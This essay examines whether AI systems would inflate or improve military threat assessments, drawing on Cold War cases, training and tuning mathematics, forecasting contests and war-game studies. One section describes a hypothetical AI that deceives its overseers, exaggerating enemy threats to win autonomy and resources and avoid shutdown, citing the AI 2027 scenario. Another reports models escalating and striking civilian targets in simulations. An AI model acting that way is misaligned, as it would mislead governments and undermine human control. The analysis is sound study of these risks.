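In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, fired Mike Collins, the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Gabbard's office said the two had opposed President Trump but gave no examples. The office said the wider aim was to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence.

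Trump had claimed that Venezuela's government was working with the gang Tren de Aragua, and used this to justify deporting Venezuelans under a wartime law. The council had recently contradicted him, judging in a memo quoted in The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials* that the government was probably not directing the gang in the United States. Gabbard's acting chief of staff had reportedly asked analysts to "rethink" their view. CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* cautions that officials can make such requests for legitimate as well as political reasons.

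In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the director of the DIA. The DIA had preliminarily assessed that American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites delayed the country's nuclear program by only months. Trump called this "flat out wrong" and said the strikes had completely destroyed the sites, according to Saudi Gazette's *Pentagon fires intelligence chief after Iran attack assessment* (2025). The Pentagon gave no official explanation for the firing, but officials cited a "loss of confidence," according to Newser's *Hegseth Fires Top Pentagon Intelligence Official* (2025).

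The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it. Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025) reports that Hegseth also fired the chief of the Navy Reserve and an admiral who oversaw the Navy's special forces, neither of whom ran an intelligence agency. Whatever the reason for the firing, it may affect how other analysts behave. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that analysts are learning to keep quiet from firings and canceled security clearances.

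The president wanted the threat to appear larger in the first case and smaller in the second. His justification for the deportations depended on Venezuela's government being behind the gang, and his claim that the strikes had worked depended on Iran's program being in ruins. Analysts who fear for their jobs could therefore overstate or understate a threat, depending on what the president has already said.

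### Leaders who resisted a high estimate

Eisenhower resisted heavy pressure to accept claims of a missile gap. He had seen the U-2 photographs, and he turned down much of the spending that the Gaither committee urged, including a national system of fallout shelters. He was right about the missiles, but he also had reasons to prefer a low estimate of Soviet strength, since he wanted to limit the budget and a Soviet lead would have been his administration's failure.

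In February 1961, about three months after Kennedy won an election in which he had warned of a missile gap, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters at a background briefing that there was no gap. Two days later Kennedy said it was too early to judge. McNamara's candor is evidence against the idea that leaders always defend a useful exaggeration. But it did not stop the missile buildup, so the admission hurt the new administration less than it might seem.

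Civilian oversight therefore does not reliably lower threat estimates. Civilians may push an estimate down when they want to save money or claim success, as Eisenhower did, and up when they want support for a weapon or a war. In 1969, a civilian reviewer would have had reason to make the SS-9 look more dangerous if they answered to Laird, and less dangerous if they answered to the senators fighting Safeguard.

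## The case that AI threat assessments would be inflated

People with careers or budgets to protect can choose the text an AI system learns from, rate its drafts and decide whether to buy it, and cautious developers can build worst-case assumptions into it. The system could therefore exaggerate threats for much the same reasons people do, even though it has no career or budget of its own. A computerized threat assessment that the Soviet Union tried in the 1980s shows early forms of several of these problems.

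### The Soviet computer that scored the balance of power

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed a computer model to compare Soviet power with American power. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the country's top leadership, that it could no longer make such comparisons without one. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had also asked for Team B, gives the fullest description of the model. It held 40,000 weighted items of data, and a staff of about 200 kept them up to date. KGB specialists reportedly chose factors they thought had decided World War II.

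The model scored Soviet power against American power, which was set at 100. The specialists thought the Soviet Union was safe from an American first strike at a score of 60 and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 its score had fallen to 45.

That score may have been a fair measure of Soviet weakness. The board thought the model would have shown that, after an American surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the warheads they needed. Inferring a risk of war from that weakness was less sound. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they took a falling score as a sign of danger even if nobody in Washington was considering an attack. The board suspected that a number from a computer also appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

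In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide search for signs of one. The search and a related computer model are both known as RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack." According to *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study by Fischer, officers in London were to watch for lights burning late in government offices, mass slaughter of cattle, and a rise in the price paid for blood, although British donors give blood for free. A KGB catalogue from 1984–85 contains 292 indicators, some about the White House parking lot, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

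In February 1983 Moscow ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed that an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The station sent alarming reports anyway, in the board's words "to try to satiate Moscow's demands," so a standing order to report on one danger seems to have been enough to produce them.

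All three explanations of Cold War inflation have some support here. Fischer writes that Soviet intelligence had "a vested interest in promoting a dire threat assessment," and reports a British claim that the KGB played up the threat for its own bureaucratic purposes. But Soviet intelligence officers also remembered that Stalin had blamed them for the surprise German attack of 1941, which may be why RYaN used an "explicit worst case methodology." The order for RYaN also came from the Soviet leadership. In an earlier article for the CIA, *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations*, Fischer considered whether the services wanted bigger budgets and missions, and noted that evidence for any of the explanations was scarce.

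Historians disagree about how much RYaN mattered. The board believed that key Soviet leaders came to fear an American first strike, perhaps under cover of a NATO exercise such as Able Archer in November 1983, but it could not tell how far the computer model had influenced them. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used archives from across the former Soviet bloc and found that RYaN was then "little more than a fledgling research and development project." A Stasi (1984) note fits that view. It records that KGB experts were explaining a new early-detection system to East German colleagues nine months after the exercise. In July 1981, two months after the speech to the KGB, Andropov told East Germany's security minister that the Americans were arming for a war but did not want to begin one. The National Security Archive (2018) rejects the idea that 1983 was a "non crisis" and sees it as an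 example of hair-trigger thinking. Either way, the London station sent warnings that its own officers did not believe.

### Learning from slanted archives

A language model trained on old threat assessments learns to write what the agencies wrote, even where events proved them wrong. For example, the US agencies' 1975 forecast of Soviet modernization was far too high, but training rewards the model for reproducing it. The model could learn of the mistake from the CIA's 1989 review, but the archive contains only one such review, compared with thirteen consecutive annual estimates that were too high.

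A model can learn a slant from its training data whatever caused the slant, so this argument is compatible with every explanation of past inflation. It holds only if the archive leans one way on the question at hand and developers neither train nor test the model on what later happened. The American record meets the first condition only for some periods. A model trained on the estimates from 1963 to 1966 would probably underestimate Soviet missile numbers.

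A slant could be harder to notice if the services share a model. In 1960 the Army and Navy recorded lower missile forecasts than the Air Force, so readers could see that the services disagreed. If every service drafts with a model trained on the same joint estimates, their reports may agree because of that shared text, and readers may mistake the agreement for confirmation. American analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq when they counted several reports from one source as independent. The slant could also outlast the people who caused it if agencies file the model's drafts and train the next model on them.

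Some customers may want slanted assessments. In a June 2024 article described by Recorded Future, researchers at a Chinese police university warned that careless use of ChatGPT could undermine the Communist Party's ideological leadership of intelligence work, and listed "ideological neutrality" among the ideas it might spread. Researchers at China's Academy of Military Science had complained the year before that they had too few texts on defense technology to train a model well, partly because many are secret. Each biased report has more influence on a model trained on fewer texts.

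### When training counts a miss more heavily

Developers who worry that a model will miss threats can count each real threat several times in training. They are following the same reasoning as the cautious analyst, and the effect is easy to calculate.

Let p be the true probability that a site holds a missile launcher, and q the probability the model gives. A common training rule penalizes the model by −ln q if the launcher is there and −ln(1 − q) if it is not. If real launchers count w times, the average penalty is

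−wp ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The penalty is lowest where its slope is zero, which means where wp / q = (1 − p) / (1 − q). Solving for q gives

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With w = 20, a true probability of 5 percent becomes 1 / 1.95, or 51 percent. The distortion is largest for unlikely threats.

| True probability | Model's output when w = 20 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

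Under the US intelligence standard, "probably" starts at 55 percent. A weighted model would assign that probability to a site with only a 6 percent chance of holding a launcher.

Anyone who knows w can reverse the effect with

p = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

Correcting a score of 51 percent for a weight of 20 gives 5 percent. The weighting doesn't change the order of the sites, so it does no harm if analysts use the scores only to decide which site to check first.

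The weighting causes errors when someone reads the output as a probability and then adjusts again for the harm of a miss. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, leaders should act once the true probability passes 1 in 21. At that point a model with w = 20 outputs 50 percent, because the weighting already accounts for the greater harm of a miss. An official who doesn't know this might apply the 1-in-21 threshold to the model's output, and would then act once the true probability passed 1 in 401.

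Developers can also introduce a weight without meaning to. If launchers are present at 2 percent of sites but a developer trains the model on equal numbers of sites with and without launchers, the effect is the same as setting w to 49. Balancing the training data like this is a common way to help a model learn about rare events. An analyst who doesn't know about the balancing could still estimate w by checking how often the predicted events happened, but nobody can do that for an event as rare as a nuclear attack.

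In 1984 US agencies confidently dismissed Soviet fears of war as propaganda. The advisory board that later reviewed RYaN thought the agencies should have listed each plausible explanation with two ratings, one for how likely it was and one for the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. A weighted model combines likelihood and risk into a single figure, and officials cannot separate them unless the vendor discloses the weight.

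### Drafts that please the people who rate them

Suppose the staff of a missile-defense command compare pairs of draft assessments, one alarming and one calm, that fit the evidence equally well. The staff prefer the alarming draft 60 percent of the time, and they may not know they have this mild preference.

In a widely used form of tuning, developers turn such choices into scores. The difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. They then train the model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of the training is to multiply the odds of an alarming draft by

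1.5^(1/β).

If the original model wrote equal numbers of alarming and calm drafts, a β of 1 makes 60 percent of them alarming, which matches the raters' preference. A β of 0.5 makes it 69 percent. At 0.1, a common setting, the odds of an alarming draft are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so 98 percent of the drafts are alarming. Real training rarely reaches the ideal result, but a slight preference among raters can still produce a strong bias in the model.

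The interest explanation could carry over to AI through the people who rate its drafts. Officers whose programs depend on a threat are often the people who know most about it, so a developer has good reason to ask them for ratings. The engineers and intelligence staff who sit on the steering group for a weapon's threat report would be obvious candidates. For the ratings to cause inflation, most of the raters must share the same bias and be unable to check the drafts against the facts. The second condition holds for any forecast of what China will have in 2044.

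Raters can also train a model to understate threats. In 1967 General Westmoreland's staff would presumably have marked down a draft that put enemy strength in Vietnam at 500,000, and a model tuned on their ratings would have learned to leave the village militia out of the count. An analyst who saw the director of the DIA lose his job in 2025 might give a poor rating to a draft that reports little damage from an American strike. Tuning on ratings would therefore inflate threats only where the raters or their superiors benefit from a large threat.

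### Buying the system that finds the most

A vendor's system can also overstate a threat because the customer chose it for finding more. Imagine that five vendors count missile launchers in satellite photographs of a region that has 100 of them, although nobody knows that. Each system consistently counts too many or too few, but the errors average zero across vendors, with a standard deviation of 20 launchers. The highest of the five counts will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the truth, or 123 launchers. A customer who buys the system that finds the most will therefore usually get one that exaggerates, even if every vendor was trying to be accurate. The four losing vendors then have a reason to make their systems more sensitive before the next competition.

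The customer can largely eliminate the problem by testing the systems on a range with a known number of hidden mock launchers and deducting points for false alarms. Troops in combat are another check because they soon lose patience with a system that sends them to empty fields. But no customer can test a forecast for the 2040s on a range. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon plans to fund systems mainly according to usage and "mission impact," and a frightening forecast that many officers read could do well on both.

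Vendors may also profit from the threat itself. The Arms Control Association notes that when the US government wants a technical assessment of foreign missile defenses, it often hires firms that could win the contracts to develop countermeasures. Convair, which built the Atlas missile, had a similar stake when one of its executives insisted in 1958 that the CIA was missing Soviet missile tests. Some firms now sell both threat-detection software and weapons. Anduril, an American company, makes drones and interceptors as well as Lattice, which combines sensor data to detect and track threats.

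Companies have practical reasons to design a sensor and an interceptor together, so selling both does not show that a company distorts its warnings. If a company did distort them, it might misstate the kind of threat as much as the size. A firm that sells interceptors for small drones gains from reports of many small drones, but not from a report of a new missile that its interceptors cannot stop.

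Purchasing can inflate assessments only if the customer rewards the number or severity of threats found and can't tell how accurate the assessments are until after it signs the contract. A military service that wants a new interceptor also has little reason to question a vendor whose software supports the case for it.

### Looking harder where the last alarm came from

Intelligence agencies cannot watch everywhere, so they send satellites and drones to the places that seem most suspicious. An AI system trained on what those sensors find may rate these places as more dangerous than they are because they were watched more closely.

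Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this problem in software that tells police where to patrol. Officers record more crime in the places they visit, the software learns from their records, and it sends them back to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rate. They prove mathematically why this happens.

As a simple example, suppose a satellite can photograph one of two regions each day, and each region has a 30 percent chance of yielding a detection when photographed. The system chooses a region at random, in proportion to past detections. By luck, region A starts with two detections and region B with one, so the satellite is twice as likely to photograph A. On average, A will then produce two-thirds of all detections, although the regions are identical. More data will not correct the mistake, because the system's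 own choices determine where the data come from. If A's true rate were slightly higher, say 33 percent, its share of detections would gradually approach 100 percent.

Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on patrols, weaken the loop but cannot remove it. For a military system, the nearest equivalent might be tips from agents or defectors. The loop stops if the developers change what the system learns from. In the satellite example, they could weight each detection by one divided by the chance that the satellite would visit that region. A detection in A would then count 1.5 times and one in B three times, and the estimates for the two regions would become equal over time.

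The loop described so far moves suspicion from one place to another without necessarily raising the total, but false alarms can raise it. If the software wrongly flags an empty site on 10 percent of looks, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 65 percent after ten looks (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 88 percent after twenty. An agency that lists a site as suspect after a single flag, and ignores the looks that found nothing, will eventually list most of the empty sites it watches closely. It may also miss real launchers in the places it has stopped watching.

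This mechanism fits the explanation that threat inflation comes from thin evidence, since it doesn't require bias or anyone who profits. RYaN had some of the same features. Moscow's fear led it to demand more reports of Western war preparations, and the London officers suspected that their own reports had contributed to that fear.

### A system with goals of its own

All of this could happen even if the AI system had no goals of its own. Some researchers who study how to keep AI systems under human control worry that a system might also exaggerate threats on purpose. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued around 2010 that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve that goal. A system that advises a government on threats could pursue both aims by reporting that an enemy is about to pull ahead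 and that only a faster, more independent AI could respond in time. The interest explanation would then apply to the AI system as it does to an armed service.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes an episode of this kind. In one of its two endings, an AI system that secretly has its own aims stresses the military danger from China and promises to put the United States ahead if the government gives it broad autonomy and resources. The scenario compares these arguments to the missile gap. It is a detailed story about how events might go, so it can show that the argument is coherent but not how likely the events are.

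The argument also depends on more assumptions than the others. The system must have aims that last beyond a single task, and it must understand that its assessments affect how much computing power or authority it receives. It must also consistently mislead its overseers, including any other AI systems that check the same evidence. Even such a system might play down a foreign threat to keep officials calm if it expected them to take direct control in a crisis. It would also have reason to understate the risk of giving more authority to AI.

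## The case that AI would make threat assessments more accurate

People who want more AI in intelligence work compare it with human analysts, who have also made serious mistakes. Analysts have careers to protect, while a language model has no promotion or budget at stake. Analysts also cannot read everything that reaches them. A model can read far more and work through the same file a hundred times. Analysts seldom learn how often they were right, but a model's accuracy can be measured by having it answer thousands of questions whose outcomes soon become known. Intelligence officials mostly stress AI's speed and the volume of material it can process. Some analysts hope AI will counter human bias, and forecasting researchers point to its scores against expert human forecasters.

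### How well officials judge uncertain facts

The largest public test of national security officials' judgment is Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College (not the Benjamin Friedman of the Cato Institute chapter), surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners while they attended military colleges. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true.

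The officials made 63,130 judgments and were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true only 57 percent of the time, and statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time.

Friedman graded them with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 percent did worse than 0.25. They could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but overconfidence cancelled the benefit. Saying 90 percent about statements that are true 57 percent of the time gives an average score of

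0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9² ≈ 0.35,

while saying 57 percent would give about 0.25.

Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe the statements they were asked to judge. For 280 questions, he randomly gave each official one of two opposite versions, such as that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, or that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The average probabilities officials gave for the two versions should have added up to 100 percent, but they added up to 110 percent.

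He thinks this bias may contribute to threat inflation, but its direction depends on the question. An analyst who considers whether Iraq wants aluminum tubes for a nuclear program will lean towards yes, and so will one who considers whether Iraq wants them for ordinary rockets. Agencies ask about the threat more often than about the harmless explanation, so even honest officials with nothing to gain could raise too many false alarms.

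These were quick survey answers, and finished intelligence goes through much more review. Friedman notes that studies of real intelligence forecasts have had mixed results. One found that Canadian analysts were underconfident in 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East. Another found that US estimates on nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over time. Agencies can also improve somewhat without AI. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not.

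### Reading more of the evidence

The National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). CIA director John Ratcliffe argues that his agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier warns that the intelligence agencies could become obsolete if they do not change.

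Faster reading can make an estimate more accurate when the answer is already in the files. For example, software that compared all the attachés' photographs of Soviet bombers might have found the gaps in the tail numbers sooner. Such software would have helped less with the missile gap, because the files did not yet contain the satellite pictures that settled the question.

AI might also help analysts who have settled on the wrong explanation. Cooper (2024), in *AI and Intelligence Analysis*, gives the example of Israeli intelligence before the 1973 Yom Kippur War. It was convinced that Egypt and Syria would not attack until they could counter Israel's air power, and it interpreted new reports to fit that belief. Cooper, a US Army intelligence officer, thinks that AI can reduce such errors by finding connections that people overlook, but that it cannot eliminate them.

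The intelligence agencies' research arm started a program called REASON in 2023 with a similar aim. Bokhari's *LLMs to Fill the Void* describes how REASON's software compares competing explanations and shows analysts relevant evidence they have missed, including evidence against their own view. In 1958, it could have presented the two readings of the pause in Soviet missile tests side by side. Such a tool could reduce missed threats as well as false alarms, provided the contrary evidence exists.

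### An experiment with 30 soldiers

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI tool helps people analyze a file under time pressure. They randomly assigned 30 serving soldiers from a German master's program in intelligence to work with or without the tool. One dropped out for technical reasons, leaving 14 with the tool and 15 without it.

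Each participant had 30 minutes to study the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria, using the same 50 news articles. About a third of the articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing and a third were distractions. The tool answered questions in ordinary language, summarized articles and tagged names and places. The other group had a keyword search. The researchers graded everyone against the answers of seven experienced military analysts, who had no time limit and took nearly four hours on average.

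Participants with the tool scored 18.2 points on average, compared with 11.5 for those without it. Based on the spread of scores within each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is roughly 2 to 12 points. The tool therefore very likely helped with this task, but the sample is too small to show whether it helped a little or a lot. The AI group's probability judgments were also closer to the experts', but that result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

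The clearest gains came on questions with short factual answers. On questions that called for a longer argument, which are closer to a real threat assessment, Nitzl and colleagues found no significant difference. They also scored participants on whether they agreed with seven military analysts rather than on whether their answers were true. If those analysts had all exaggerated a threat, a participant who exaggerated it too would have scored higher.

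Two trick questions are especially relevant to threat inflation. One was which other nations had joined the American strike that followed the gas attack, and the answer was none. The other was what signs there were of a conventional explosion without poison gas, and the articles contained none. The AI search got both wrong because it always found a passage that seemed to answer the question. An officer who asks such a tool where the other launch sites are could get a list even if there are no others. Newer models may do better, and a buyer can check for this fault with questions whose correct answer is "none."

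### An adviser without a career

Richard Helms cut a paragraph from the 1969 estimate to protect the CIA's standing, and the KGB's London officers sent warnings they did not believe. An AI model has no job to lose, so fear for a career cannot make it omit findings or send warnings like those.

An AI system has no career to protect, but its assessments can still reflect the aims and career interests of the people who train it, rate its drafts and decide whether to buy it. Cooper warns that it may also amplify any bias in the assessments it learned from.

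In *AI and expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate because they cannot watch a foreign missile site themselves. An agency that gives part of this work to a model delegates it again, partly to the model's vendor, so the president then depends on the interests of both the agency and the vendor.

A model's instructions can also bias its assessments. Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives the same instructions to the many language models it tests. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, these include a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time." That is sensible advice on a site where about 70 percent of yes-or-no questions resolve to "no." A missile-defense command could write instructions that favor the worst case instead, and the model would have no professional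 reputation to give it a reason to resist them.

Supporters can reply that a model's instructions, training data and ratings leave a record that outsiders could inspect if the agency let them, while the hints that shape a human analyst's draft often leave none. Agencies with opposed interests could also tune separate models and compare the results. Krishna and Morgan found that consulting a second expert always helps when the two experts have opposed interests.

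### Running the same file again

A model can assess the same evidence twice with no memory of the first attempt, which an analyst cannot do. This makes a counterfactual test possible, in which a tester changes one irrelevant fact and checks whether the answer changes. For example, the tester could supply the 1958 record of Soviet missile tests and say that the request came from the Air Force, then repeat it with the Navy's name. If the forecast is higher for the Air Force, the model is responding to something other than the evidence.

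Averaging repeated runs reduces random error. Suppose a model counts 30 launchers too many on average, and its answers vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 20. The average of n runs has a standard deviation of 20/√n, so 100 runs reduce it to 2. But the average is still about 30 launchers too high, and its consistency may make the error more convincing.

Asking several models helps only if their mistakes differ. If each of k models has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

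σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If each model's error has a standard deviation of 20 launchers, averaging the estimates of five models with uncorrelated errors reduces it to about 9. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to about 18, which is hardly better than using one model.

Developers tend to rely on the same models. After its spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, Metaculus surveyed their developers. The ten best-placed respondents had all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine had used GPT-5.4. If every intelligence agency relied on the same model, a fault in it could appear in all their reports.

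People share faults too. All 19 groups of officials in Friedman's study were overconfident, though they came from many countries and professions. A developer who finds a fault in a widely used model can correct it everywhere at once, while an agency has to retrain people one by one.

Repeatability also lets someone rerun a model until it gives the answer they want. If a model reaches an alarming conclusion in 5 percent of runs, the chance of getting it at least once in 30 runs is 79 percent (1 − 0.95³⁰). The advantage of repeated runs therefore depends on agencies keeping all the answers.

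### Contests with expert forecasters

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Later forecasting tournaments identified "superforecasters," people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events. Researchers now measure AI forecasts against those of superforecasters and other experts.

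Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far.

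| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 corresponds to giving the actual outcome a 49 percent chance when the professionals gave it 60 percent, and a score of −0.26 corresponds to giving it 59.8 percent. The summer difference between the bots and the professionals is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Adding more bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

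In September 2026, the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, gave up an earlier view that models could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions.

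These contests are only partly about geopolitics. The spring tournament covered 17 categories, including sports and cryptocurrencies, and one typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver. A good overall score therefore does not show that a bot can judge a foreign army.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, found a similar result for AI, but the evidence is weaker. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in autumn 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081. These scores are not comparable with Friedman's because the questions were different. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, so the institute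 had to adjust for differences in difficulty between old and new questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, unlike the teams whose forecasts the company sells. It adds that ForecastBench shows AI systems the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, and that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that no forecaster on ForecastBench reliably beat the price it was given. The superforecasters' median forecast came close but also fell short. *Beyond Brier* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) used a different test and found that models added almost nothing beyond the market price, while superforecasters added much more.

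An AI that forecasts well by copying market prices would have nothing to copy in a threat assessment of a secret warhead factory, because no public market sets a price on the factory's output. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026. The Metaculus contests already avoid the outdated comparison by giving people and bots the same questions in the same season.

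### From a few months to ten years

A model's accurate short-term forecasts may be little evidence that its projection for the 2040s is accurate. If China had 620 warheads and added 20 a year, a model that predicted 100 a year would be 20 warheads too high after three months, an error of about 3 percent that outsiders could not detect. After ten years it would be 800 too high. US agencies had the same problem with their forecasts of Soviet missiles in the 1960s.

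Officials may also want answers to conditional questions, such as how many warheads China would build if the United States expanded its missile defenses. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected the models to improve gradually but thought they were still behind the best superforecasters.

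The institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to study cause and effect. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they cannot do with a real country such as China. They can use the game to test whether a model can predict the consequences of a decision, but real governments may not behave like the game's players.

Supporters of AI can fairly reply that the human record on long forecasts is poor too. They can also break a distant forecast into many questions with earlier answers, such as how many silos China will finish next year. Anthony Vassalo, a director of the forecasting initiative at the research organization RAND, says human forecasters would need months just to make first forecasts on all the questions RAND follows (quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes*, 2025).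 An AI could update its answers every day. Those answers would not prove a forecast for 2044 right, but they could reveal a mistaken assumption years before then.

Both people and AI still struggle to predict sudden accelerations. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI did solve one. Forecasters who expect slow change will raise fewer false alarms, but they could also miss a buildup like the Soviet one of the 1960s.

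## What tests and military use show about AI models

Experiments so far give no clear answer on whether language models tend to overstate threats. Models escalated readily in several simulated crises, but escalation is a choice of action, while a threat assessment is an estimate. A model could judge an enemy's strength correctly and still recommend an attack, or overestimate the enemy and recommend surrender. The few results on estimates differ between models. The studies of tuning deal with shoppers, voters and people asking for advice, so they are only indirect evidence of what tuning for a military customer would do.

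### War games measure what a model chooses to do

Much of the worry about AI and escalation goes back to an experiment by Rivera and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and in each run one model played all eight countries in a 14-day crisis. Every day, each country picked from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models were prone to arms races and to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons.

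GPT-4-Base, the only model that developers had not tuned on human ratings, escalated more than the others. This suggests that tuning on ratings does not always push a model towards alarm, although one untuned model is weak evidence. The raters of commercial chatbots probably preferred cautious answers, which may explain why the tuned models were calmer. The staff of a missile-defense command might reward different answers.

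Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 geopolitical scenarios and collected 66,000 pairs of questions and answers. Elbaum and Panter report that the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. Although changing the country's name resembles a counterfactual test, a country's identity is relevant to the advice. The United States has military options that most countries lack, so different advice for it is not necessarily biased.

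Elbaum and Panter then tried to reduce the escalation. They reran the neutral version of the 2024 game, which starts without an invasion or cyberattack, with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate quickly. They varied its temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, and added short instructions. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The table gives the average score per country over ten runs of each setup.

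| Change to the model | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The model took no nuclear actions when given the de-escalation instruction. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their result can also worry a skeptic, because fewer than 50 words from the customer more than halved the model's aggressiveness. They did not test whether an instruction that short could raise it as easily. They also didn't score how well the countries achieved their aims, so the experiment cannot show whether the calmer choices were better.

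*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined which targets GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose in 90 simulated conflicts set in three regions. All three attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as the conflicts went on. These are serious faults in a system that recommends targets, but they do not show that the models overestimated the enemy's strength.

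Drinkall cautions that the results do not predict how models adapted for military use would behave. One such model is Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 tuned for military planning and the analysis of adversaries, which Scale AI released in November 2024. All the war games described so far used ordinary commercial or openly available models, not the tuned systems that matter most to the argument about threat inflation.

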